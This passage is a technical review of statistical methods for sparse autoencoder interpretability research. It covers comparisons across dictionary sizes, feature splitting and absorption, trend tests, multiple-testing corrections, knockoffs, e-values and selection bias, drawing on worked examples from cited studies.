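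They also give an example of a result that passes a comparison with one null but fails with another. In the GRPO model, a few latents receive a far larger share of the total link weight than they would if the weights were shuffled. A researcher who looked only at this model could report a highly significant effect of reinforcement learning. But the original model has almost the same concentration, with 1% of latents receiving 42.7% of the weight.

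Chen and colleagues could also detect the change from supervised fine-tuning after replacing the trained SAE with an encoder that has random directions. Learned latents are useful for describing that change, but apparently aren't needed to detect it. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main result, since the researchers tried only one random encoder and judged it against the GRPO reruns.

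## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same number of latents, so scores from any pair of such runs are on the same scale. Changing the dictionary size changes that scale because it raises the score that unrelated dictionaries would get and limits the score that related ones can reach. It also often changes the sparsity and how each latent is trained. A difference between sizes can therefore be large and appear in every run without reflecting any difference in the features the SAEs learned.

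### More latents, better matches by chance

A latent's best cosine tends to rise with the number of candidates. For random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the approximate formula gives a best cosine of 0.145 among 3,072 latents and 0.175 among 131,072. A more exact calculation gives 0.13 and 0.16, which is the same rise of 0.03.

This rise has little effect on a shared fraction with a cutoff of 0.7. Even if all the random directions lay in the same 50 dimensions, where the average best cosine would rise from 0.48 to 0.58, fewer than one latent in a thousand would reach 0.7 by chance. The rise affects the mean maximum cosine more. Suppose half the latents of a small SAE have a true counterpart with cosine 0.9 in any larger SAE, and the other half have none. As the larger SAE grows from 3,072 to 131,072 latents, the mean rises by 0.015 even though no more latents have a counterpart. If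 the directions lay in 50 dimensions, it would rise by 0.05. With enough runs, either increase would be highly statistically significant.

Scores that compare latents with human labels have the same problem. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, studied SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on two image models. For each labelled concept, such as a bird's striped breast, they found the latent whose firing best predicted the label. They scored the predictions by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of firings that occur on labelled images) and recall (the share of labelled images on which the latent fires). When they repeated this with untrained, randomly weighted SAEs, the average F1 rose steadily with dictionary size for both models and both image collections.

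To correct for this, they subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score at each size $n$:

$$\Delta(n) = F_1^{\text{trained}}(n) - F_1^{\text{untrained}}(n).$$

On bird photographs with the image model CLIP, the corrected score peaked at 256 latents for Matryoshka SAEs and at 2,048 for TopK SAEs. For JumpReLU SAEs, the score of the best single latent fell slowly as the dictionary grew. But when Klotz and colleagues let up to three latents represent a concept together, the JumpReLU score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 256 to 4,096 latents. They describe no repeated runs, so these patterns might change with new seeds.

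Subtracting the untrained score can also overcorrect, because extra random candidates only help concepts that don't already have a good latent. For example, half the concepts might have a latent with an F1 of 0.6 at both sizes, while the other half have only chance matches, which score the same as in an untrained SAE and rise from 0.1 to 0.2. The raw average then rises from 0.35 to 0.40 and the corrected average falls from 0.25 to 0.20, although the SAEs have learned the same concepts at both sizes. Reporting both curves is safer. Choosing each latent on one half of the labelled images and scoring it on the other half also helps, because it removes the advantage of picking whichever of many latents scored highest by chance.

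Klotz and colleagues' second test needs no subtraction. They made 2,933 pairs of bird images by editing a single concept in each image, then checked whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero. For TopK SAEs on CLIP, this score peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply while the matching score was still rising. The fall was milder on DINOv2, the other image model.

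### Small to large and large to small

If we match the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 one-to-one with those in a dictionary of 16,384, at most 25% of the larger dictionary's latents can have a partner, even if it contains an exact copy of every latent in the smaller one. The fraction of shared latents therefore can't be interpreted unless the researcher says which dictionary's size is the denominator.

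Matching from small to large measures how much of the smaller dictionary reappears in the larger one, while the reverse measures how much of the larger one is new. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared GPT-2 SAEs of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 879 (57%) had a close neighbour in the smallest and 657 did not. The smallest SAE has only 768 latents, so at least 111 of the 879 matches reused a partner. One-to-one matching would have capped the matched share at 50%.

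*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025), which studies a model of chemical structures, reports that in early layers over 80% of a smaller SAE's latents had a match above cosine 0.9 in a larger one. The paper interprets this as evidence that the features are largely independent of dictionary size. That interpretation is reasonable for the smaller SAE's latents, but not necessarily for the larger SAE's. If the larger dictionary were four times the size, one-to-one matches for 80% of the smaller SAE's latents would cover only 20% of the larger SAE's, and the rest could be entirely different.

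### Sparsity, training and dead latents

Other properties of an SAE often change with its size. Leask and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty throughout, and L0 rose from 35 in the smallest GPT-2 SAE to 44 in the fourth smallest, then stayed between 42 and 44. They also trained every size on the same 300 million tokens, so an average latent fired roughly 14 million times during training in the smallest SAE and 134,000 times in the largest (tokens times L0, divided by dictionary size). Liu found that runs keep becoming more alike long after reconstruction has stopped improving, so latents in the largest SAE may match poorly just because they have had less training.

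Larger dictionaries can also have more dead latents. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compares SAEs on medical image segmentation models, with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as activation dimensions, and reports a substantially higher share of dead latents at the larger sizes. Dead latents rarely match anything, so counting them can lower the shared fraction at larger sizes even if the live latents match just as well.

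Tests that delete a latent and measure the effect can be confounded by the choice of token. Researchers usually make the deletion at the token where the latent fires most strongly, which depends on the SAE (Noël 2026, *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*). Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same initial weights, each with one different training choice. Two of these SAEs had the same strongest token for a given latent only 14% of the time. Latent-specific differences between SAEs accounted for 7.6% of the variance in the effects when each SAE was measured at its own tokens, but a share indistinguishable from zero at shared tokens. All six SAEs were the same size, but a broad latent and its narrower counterparts in a larger SAE probably also fire most strongly on different tokens, so it makes sense to use shared tokens when comparing sizes.

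### Feature splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* occurs when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller one. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64 text split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII.

Cosine matching can miss such a relationship completely. If the broad latent's direction is the sum of $m$ perpendicular directions of equal length, its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.71 for a split into two and 0.58 for a split into three. A latent that splits three ways like this has no match at a cutoff of 0.7, although the larger dictionary can rebuild its direction exactly. If the narrow latents are more similar to each other, they may all pass the cutoff, but one-to-one matching still counts all but one as disagreement.

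In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *absorption* for when a general latent does not fire in some cases because a more specific latent has taken over its contribution. In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found a latent that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires there instead, and its direction includes a component for "starts with S". Deleting this latent had a large effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when they first removed the "starts with S" component.

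Absorption makes an SAE sparser, since one latent can fire in place of two. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. The researchers then changed the data so that a specific feature, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only together with a general one, present in 25%. The general latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's direction became a mixture of both features.

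Suppose we compare this SAE with one that recovered the features perfectly. The general latents still have a decoder cosine of 1, although one of them fails to fire in a fifth of the cases where it should, and their activations have a correlation of 0.87. If the mixture contains the general and specific features in equal parts, the specific latents have a cosine of 0.71, and slightly more of the general feature would put them below the cutoff. Decoder matching therefore doesn't detect the change in the general latent and may classify the specific latent as missing.

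Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and in sparser Gemma Scope SAEs, so a comparison of sizes that doesn't hold L0 constant confounds the effects of width and sparsity. Splitting is easier to allow for than absorption, because a researcher can match groups of latents instead of single ones. Klotz and colleagues found that groups of up to three latents consistently scored higher than single latents. They also allowed groups of up to three for the untrained SAE, which is essential because groups have even more opportunities than single latents to match by chance.

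### Do larger dictionaries keep the features of smaller ones?

Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find *canonical* units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They tested completeness with *stitching*, which adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checks whether reconstruction improves. Reconstruction usually improved when the added latent had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE. One such latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Adding more similar latents usually made reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already contained their information.

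"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents can be broken down by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE approximated each of 49,152 directions as a combination of about four from a set of 2,304 new ones, and explained 55% of their variance. For instance, it broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people and Germany, among others.

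Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that there is a fixed set of basic features and that larger SAEs recover more of it, starting with the most common. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a one-to-one match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. Matching by activation correlation instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

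These results conflict less than the titles suggest. In a one-to-one matching, a dictionary of 4,096 latents can match at most 3.1% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,072, so a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one and still consist almost entirely of new latents. Peng and colleagues' theory also predicts that small SAEs are incomplete.

Researchers disagree mainly over whether latents in large SAEs are basic units or combinations. Peng and colleagues found broad latents that disappeared at intermediate sizes and came back at larger ones. At 512 latents, one latent fired on 96% of the tested words beginning with "ab" and on most other words beginning with "a". The corresponding latent fired on only 24% of the "ab" words at 2,048 latents, but on 95% at 131,072. However, the number of active latents $k$ had also changed, from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest. With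 $k$ set to 128 at every size, the drop at intermediate sizes disappeared, so tight sparsity may have caused the splitting. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues all had an L0 between 35 and 44, so the same explanation could apply to their combined latents. Repeating the meta-SAE analysis at several values of L0 would test this.

### How many runs support each side

Leask and colleagues used one SAE of each size. Finding a single useful latent that a particular small SAE lacks is enough to show that this SAE is incomplete. But the comparison can't establish that the 657 new latents are due to size, because a second 768-latent SAE trained with a different seed would also contain latents that the first lacks.

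They do report one figure whose sampling error can be calculated. A language model read descriptions of a latent's parts and had to pick that latent out of five, where chance accuracy is 20%. It was right for 73% of 1,000 sampled latents, which gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 76%. This interval applies only to the one SAE and one meta-SAE tested.

Peng and colleagues also trained one SAE per size for each embedding model, but they repeated three of the Gemini sizes with another seed and, separately, with $k = 128$:

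| Latents | Matched in another seed of the same size | Matched in every larger SAE | The same, other seed | The same, $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 57.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 48.8% | 39.3% |

The shares for the two seeds are very close, but with only two runs the *t* multiplier is 12.7, so the 95% intervals can still be wide. The interval is 71.9% to 73.4% for 4,096 latents and 46% to 71% for 512 latents. Both seeds were compared with the same larger SAEs, so the intervals don't cover variation from retraining the larger SAEs.

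Sparsity had a much larger effect than the seed. Raising $k$ in the 4,096-latent SAE lowered its share by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 6 for Nemotron, but at 32,768 latents it raised Nemotron's share from 38.9% to 41.5%. These controls changed $k$ only in the smaller SAE and kept the original larger ones, so they do not compare sizes at one fixed sparsity. The finding of about 70% is therefore fairly robust to the smaller SAE's seed but depends on how sparsity changes with size.

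At 32,768 latents, only 54.5% of latents have a match in another seed of the same size, and 48.5% have one in every larger SAE, which suggests that size adds little to the disagreement. At 512 latents, the drop is much larger, from 92% to 59%. The table's rows are hard to compare, however, because a latent from the smallest SAE has to match in eight larger SAEs, and one from the 32,768-latent SAE in only two. If every match had an independent probability of 0.95, this difference alone would produce 66%, 77% and 90% in the three rows.

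### A design for comparing sizes

A better study would train several runs at every size, with new seeds for each. It would also either hold L0 constant or train each size at several L0 values and compare the resulting curves. The curves are more informative, because an L0 that suits a small dictionary may be too low for a large one. Training length also needs to be chosen carefully, because each latent in a larger dictionary gets less training from the same number of tokens.

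Every agreement score between sizes needs two reference values. The lower one comes from random dictionaries of the same two sizes, which extends what *PhysSAE* does for dictionaries of equal size. The upper one is the agreement between runs of the same size, which shows how much a latent's absence from a larger SAE could be due to retraining. Researchers should report matches from small to large and from large to small, and compare each with both reference values.

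It also helps to group the smaller SAE's latents by how often they reappear in other runs of the same size, because if a latent rarely reappears, its absence from a larger dictionary is weak evidence about the effect of size. Gerasimov and colleagues did something similar across layers, using 21 SAEs for each layer of GPT-2, and found that stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer.

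Five runs at each of two dictionary sizes give 25 pairs with one SAE of each size, but these pairs come from only ten runs. To get a standard error for the average match, the researcher can jackknife the small-dictionary runs and the large-dictionary runs separately and add the two variances.

For scores that belong to a single run, such as probing accuracy, a permutation test can shuffle the size labels. If the study covers several models or layers, the test should shuffle labels only within *blocks* of runs from the same model and layer, since runs from different layers are not exchangeable. If later layers score higher and most of the large dictionaries come from later layers, shuffling across all runs would make the effect of layer look like an effect of size. Even with equal numbers of each size in every layer, shuffling across layers would widen the shuffled distribution and reduce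 power, because scores differ between layers.

Blocks also allow smaller *p*-values when there are few runs. With two runs of each of two sizes on one layer, there are six ways to assign the size labels, and the smallest two-sided *p*-value is 0.33. With three such layers, there are 6³ = 216 assignments, and the smallest *p*-value is 0.009. The test statistic is the difference between sizes within each layer, averaged over the layers. A significant result applies to those layers, and the difference may be concentrated in one of them.

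### One trend test or several pairwise tests

Suppose recipes A and B differ only in size, with 16,384 latents in A and 32,768 in B. We add a recipe C with 65,536 latents and five runs that score 0.724, 0.731, 0.737, 0.741 and 0.747. The means are then 0.721, 0.730 and 0.736. Welch's test for each pair gives:

| Comparison | Difference | *p* | *p* multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.009 | 0.085 | 0.26 |
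| B and C | 0.006 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| A and C | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.054 |

Multiplying each *p*-value by three is a simple correction for having done three tests, and it leaves no significant difference. But these tests ignore the order of the sizes. A *trend test* uses the order by fitting one line to all 15 scores against the logarithm of dictionary size. The slope is 0.0075 per doubling of the dictionary, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.013 and a *p*-value of about 0.008. The *p*-value is lower because the researcher does one test instead of three and estimates the spread between runs from all 15.

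The permutation version shuffles the 15 scores among the three sizes and counts how often the slope is at least as steep as the observed one, in either direction. With several layers, it shuffles scores within each layer and averages the slopes. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test, a rank-based alternative, counts the pairs of runs from different sizes in which the larger dictionary scores higher. Here it does in 62 of the 75 pairs, and *p* is about 0.01.

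A trend can be significant even if some steps don't improve accuracy, and these data don't establish whether going from B to C improves it. A trend test can also miss a real effect that changes direction, like the peaks at moderate sizes that Klotz and colleagues report. If the means were 0.721, 0.736 and 0.721, the slope would be zero. A researcher who expects a peak should instead test for any difference among the sizes or decide, before seeing the scores, to compare the middle size with the other two.

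### Testing whether a conclusion depends on size

Dictionary size sometimes matters only because it could affect a comparison of something else, such as the models the SAEs are trained on. In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) use SAEs to compare eight image models built for pathology and three for ordinary photographs. Their score, BioScore, measures how closely groups of latents follow the locations of 52 cell identities in tissue, which they determine from gene activity. The models' activations differ in dimension, so an SAE with eight latents per dimension has between 6,144 and 20,480 latents. The researchers sort each model's latents into 3,000 groups so that every model has the same number of chances to match a cell identity.

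They then varied the size and sparsity of the SAEs, with five seeds for each setting, and checked whether the ranking of the 11 models changed. They used ungrouped latents here because some of the smaller dictionaries had fewer than 3,000 active latents. *Kendall's tau* measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs that are in the same order in both, minus the share that are in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings.

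| SAE | Mean BioScore | Kendall's tau with the main setting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 latents per dimension, $k = 64$ (main setting) | 0.319 | |
| 4 latents per dimension | 0.309 | 0.96 |
| 16 latents per dimension | 0.322 | 0.96 |
| $k = 32$ | 0.315 | 0.89 |
| $k = 128$ | 0.320 | 1.00 |

Eleven models form 55 pairs, so a tau of 0.96 means that halving or doubling the dictionary reversed the order of only one pair. The mean score rises slightly with size, as it would if more latents gave more chances to match.

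Rankings from two single seeds had an average tau of only 0.83. Using one seed per size would therefore have been a poor test, because a few reversed pairs could have come from the change in either seed or size. The 0.83 doesn't prove that the seed matters more than the size, because the comparison of sizes used averages over five seeds, which are less noisy.

Tau can also be high when runs disagree about the order of models with similar scores. Vilars and colleagues found that every pathology model beat every photograph model in all 25 pairings of their seeds, so the order of 24 of the 55 pairs never changed. Only the six best pathology models changed order from seed to seed. A tau of 0.83 corresponds to about 4.7 reversed pairs on average, all of which must be among the 15 pairs formed by these six models, so tau within that group is a little below 0.4. The finding that pathology models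 score higher holds across seeds and sizes, but a single run is weak evidence of which of the six is best.

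## Testing many latents, metrics and layers at once

Comparing recipes A, B and C took three tests, and multiplying each *p*-value by three was a workable correction. Searching an SAE for latents that respond to a concept takes one test per latent. Even if none of 16,384 latents responds, testing each at the 5% level gives about 819 false hits on average. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which Bennett, Miller and Wolford scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity. The activity disappeared once they corrected for the number of locations tested.

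The simplest correction, *Bonferroni*, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 16,384 latents, each needs a *p*-value of at most 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. A permutation test with $m$ random shuffles cannot give a *p*-value below $1/(m+1)$, so it needs at least 327,679 shuffles per latent before any latent can pass, however strongly it responds.

Bonferroni controls the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false hit in a family of tests. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false hits among all hits, counted as zero when there are none. If a list of 100 latents includes five false hits, a family-wise error has occurred, even though only 5% of the list is wrong. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes the false discovery rate as the usual choice for exploratory work. The family-wise rate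 suits a researcher who will make a separate claim about each latent.

### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg on five *p*-values

Suppose five latents have *p*-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.032, 0.038 and 0.300. Bonferroni compares each with 0.05/5 = 0.01, so only the first passes. Three other procedures sort the *p*-values and give each rank its own limit:

| Rank | *p* | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
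|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.02 | 0.0088 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.0167 | 0.03 | 0.0131 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.0250 | 0.04 | 0.0175 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.05 | 0.0219 |

*Holm* checks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one above its limit, which is $0.05/(5-i+1)$ at rank $i$. Two of the five latents pass. Holm never finds fewer hits than Bonferroni, and both control the family-wise error rate under any dependence between the latents. With many near-duplicate latents, both are stricter than necessary because they count every duplicate as a separate test.

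*Benjamini–Hochberg* controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest rank $i$ at which the *p*-value is within its limit, $0.05\,i/5$, and accepts that latent and every one above it in the table. Here that rank is four, so four latents pass, including the third, even though its *p*-value exceeds its limit.

This guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have a form of positive dependence. Roughly, this means that a higher *p*-value for a latent with no effect never makes lower *p*-values for the others more likely. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input, so one latent can displace another and the condition may fail. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, considers the dependence between latents too complicated for such assumptions. He proposes a resampling procedure that limits the probability of getting a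 chosen number or more of false hits. It allows any form of dependence, but the limit holds only in large samples.

*Benjamini–Yekutieli* also allows any dependence, but divides the Benjamini–Hochberg limits by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ for $n$ tests. The divisor is 2.28 for five tests, which leaves one hit in the table, and about 10.3 for 16,384 tests. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) tested 45 pairs of classes at a time, at many points in the training of neural networks, and the stricter correction kept only 254 of 2,707 hits. The paper's permutation test could not give a *p*-value below 2/256, so at least 31 of the 45 pairs had to reach that minimum before the stricter correction could count any of them as a hit. Benjamini–Hochberg needed only eight.

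Even when the guarantee holds, the false discovery rate is an average over studies. If 100 latents without an effect always fire together, uncorrected tests at the 5% level give no false positives in 95% of studies and 100 in the other 5%.

With enough data, very small effects can pass any of these corrections. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) therefore adds two filters when it compares two sets of proteins on 16,384 latents. A latent that passes Benjamini–Hochberg at a false discovery rate of 0.001 must also have a log odds ratio above 1 and fire in at least 5% of the sequences of interest.

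### Significant latents and the word "keys"

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for latents that fire differently when GPT-2 fails a simple task. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". It failed on 61 of 300 prompts. Of 24,576 latents, 146 remained significant after Holm correction, which the researchers preferred to Benjamini–Hochberg because they meant to interpret each significant latent by hand.

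The strongest latent had an automatic label about cryptographic keys. It fired almost only when the object was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255. But deleting the latent's contribution did not help, and correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two. Without the keys prompts, only five latents passed the Holm correction, although part of that drop must come from having just 19 failures left.

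The Holm correction accounted for the number of latents, but the tests treated 45 prompts about keys as 45 independent observations. The prompts used only eight different objects, and keys produced most of the failures, so any latent that responds to the word "keys" would pass the tests, even if it has nothing to do with the failures.

*Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (2025) describes a related problem in experiments that use SAE latents as outcomes, which it calls *effects entanglement*. If a treatment changes one property and many latents contain a little of it, all of those latents differ between the groups. More data then produces more significant results, and no multiple-testing correction removes them, because the differences are real. The paper proposes a recursive search that stratifies the data by the effects it has already found.

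### The largest difference after shuffling

A permutation test based on the maximum controls the family-wise error rate without hundreds of thousands of shuffles. To compare two sets of texts:

1. Calculate the difference in mean activation for every latent.
2. Shuffle the labels of the texts, using the same shuffle for all latents.
3. Recalculate every latent's difference and keep only the largest.
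4. Repeat, and compare each latent's original difference with the list of shuffled maxima.

If, in $b$ of $m$ shuffles, the largest difference across all latents is at least as large as a latent's own unshuffled difference, that latent's corrected *p*-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$. Nineteen shuffles are enough to reach 0.05, whatever the number of latents. Applying each shuffle to all latents preserves their correlations, so a group of near-duplicates affects the correction little more than one latent would.

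*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) applied this test to a Qwen3-1.7B SAE with about 32,000 latents. One set of texts contained answers to introspective questions that used words such as "philosophy", and the other contained recipes and repair instructions. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43, and the middle 95% of the maxima lay between 0.60 and 3.34. The maximum in the unshuffled data was 31.55, which no shuffle reached, so *p* is 1/201.

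That maximum belongs to latent 32345, which was 15th in the researchers' ranking. The top-ranked latent, which they label "philosophy-of-mind", has a difference of 11.87. The ranking used another score, which averages two comparisons: one with the recipes and instructions, and one with introspective answers that lacked the philosophical words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen correctly point out that the test is valid whichever latent has the maximum. But it rejects only the hypothesis that no latent distinguishes the two sets. If the top-ranked latent had differed by only 2, the *p*-value for the maximum would have been the same, even though that latent would have had no support.

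The top-ranked latent's raw difference of 11.87 is well above nearly all the shuffled maxima, so it passes on that measure too. But the test doesn't support its top ranking or the second comparison. Testing the ranking would have required recalculating the ranking score in every shuffle. The researchers tried a standardised score, but it looked larger under random labels than under the real ones because it divides by the standard deviation across latents, which shrinks when shuffling removes the real differences. Dividing each latent's difference by its own standard error would avoid this, and would also stop latents with large activations from dominating the maximum.

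The test's *p*-value is also weak evidence about philosophy. Introspective answers and recipes differ in many ways, so their labels were never plausibly exchangeable. The researchers also shuffled individual answers, although each prompt produced 100 of them. Shuffling whole prompts would give larger maxima, though probably not large enough to explain a gap of this size.

### Knockoffs

A *knockoff* is an artificial copy of a latent that serves as its control. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to find latents that help to tell positive from negative film reviews. Each copy has the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but adds no information about the label. A classifier receives all the latents and all the copies, and each latent gets the score

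$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the copy. For a latent that adds nothing, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores below $-t$ therefore estimates the number of false hits above $t$, and the researcher takes the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

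This keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$ for any sample size and any dependence between latents, provided the researcher knows the latents' joint distribution.

Enkhbayar analysed the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 of these 512 latents, at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had scores of −0.158 or lower.

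The copies came from a fitted normal distribution, which describes latents poorly because their activations are never negative and often exactly zero, so the 10% target is not guaranteed. The test measures whether a latent adds information beyond the other 511, so two latents that respond to the same words can each look unnecessary. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal therefore does not follow. Latents that add nothing should have negative scores half the time, and the method relies on this, so strongly negative scores are not the sign of misleading latents that he takes them to be.

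### E-values and stopping early

Researchers often check results while an evaluation is running and stop once the results look convincing, which produces false positives with ordinary tests. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, and stopping at the first significant result, gives a false positive rate of about 14%. Such checks are possible with *e-values*, which are nonnegative numbers whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value therefore has at most a 5% probability of reaching 20 under the null hypothesis.

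We can build an e-value by betting against the null hypothesis. Suppose we delete a latent's contribution on one prompt after another, and do the same with a control latent. Under the null hypothesis, deleting the latent harms the model's answer more than deleting the control does on half the prompts. We start with a value of 1, multiply it by 1.5 each time deleting the latent does more harm, and by 0.5 each time it does less. Under the null hypothesis the average factor is 1, so the bet makes no profit on average, and the probability that the running value *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. *A Tutorial on Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, by Ly, Boehm and colleagues, explains how this lets researchers monitor the evidence as it arrives and stop early.

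The *e-BH* procedure extends this to many latents. With $K$ latents, the researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $K/(0.05\,k)$, and accepts the first $k$ latents. The false discovery rate is then at most 5%, however the e-values depend on each other. Each e-value must still be valid by itself. Here that means that if the latent has no effect, a win on the next prompt is no more likely than a loss, whatever the past results were.

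In the 2026 workshop paper *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera built e-values from paired deletions. The procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs on artificial data with known answers. On GPT-2 and the same kind of task that Moghadasi and Ghaderi studied, it accepted six of 89 candidates, five of which had published interpretations that fit the task. Accepting six candidates requires each of their e-values to be at least 89/(0.05 × 6) ≈ 297, which takes 15 wins in a row in the bet above.

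Knockoffs with a normal distribution found nothing on Khera's data, but this comparison may be less informative than it seems. If Khera used the version of the knockoff formula whose numerator is at least 1, with $q = 0.05$, the method had to select at least 20 latents or none, so it could not have returned a list of six.

The same idea yields confidence intervals that stay valid as data accumulate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses them for experiments that intervene on a model's activations, including experiments that steer towards suspected failures as they run. A version that adapts to the data's variance reduced the work needed to reach a conclusion by a factor of 10 to 30. On GPT-2, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

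### The best latent looks better than it is

Choosing the latent with the largest estimated effect favours latents whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose 100 latents each have a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations between two sets of 250 documents. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09. If the estimates are independent, the largest will be about 0.72 on average. Correcting the *p*-values for multiple testing does not change this estimate.

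The ranking is unreliable too. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study, the top latent had an effect of 2.93 standard deviations and the second 2.90, each with a standard error of roughly 0.19. When the researchers drew new prompts with four other seeds, the original top latent never came first. The latents that replaced it had all been among the top five in the original sample.

*Sample splitting* removes the bias. The researcher chooses latents using one part of the documents, then estimates and tests their effects on the rest. If the first part selects 20 latents, the Holm correction only has to cover 20 tests instead of 16,384. The drawback is that each step has fewer documents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits 1,200 sequences three ways, using 60% to train the SAE, 20% to choose each latent's concept and 20% to test the effect of removing the latent's contribution.

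Splitting the data helps only if the parts don't share whatever could produce a false result. If Moghadasi and Ghaderi had split their prompts at random, "the keys" would have appeared in both parts and the top latent would have passed again. Splitting by object would have exposed the problem.

The second part should also measure what the researcher wants to claim. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure the effects of interventions. In one example, chosen after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the top-ranked of 39 latents barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Overall, latents chosen by a gradient-based estimate of their effect had larger effects on the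 new prompts than latents chosen by correlation.

Evaluating a latent on new documents still tests the same trained SAE. To test whether the latent's effect survives retraining, the researcher has to find the matching latent in another run, where the same index can refer to an unrelated latent. The researcher must fix the matching rule in advance, without using the labels, because picking the latent in the new run that responds best to the concept would select on the outcome again. A latent with no match should count as a failure to replicate, because dropping it would restrict the test to latents that reappear.

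Repeating the whole search in every run, as in the probing accuracies of A and B, removes the need to match latents across runs, but the result then describes the overall procedure rather than any particular latent.

### Metrics, layers and thresholds

A researcher who compares two recipes on the 34 metrics in Chanin's panel should expect 1.7 significant differences at the 5% level even if the recipes are identical. If the metrics were independent, the chance of at least one would be 83%. With five runs per recipe, a permutation test cannot give a *p*-value below 0.008, so no metric could pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0015. Seven runs per recipe would make passing possible. Shuffling whole runs between recipes and recording the largest standardised difference across all 34 metrics in each shuffle is better. The corrected *p*-value can then be as low as 0.008 with five runs per recipe.

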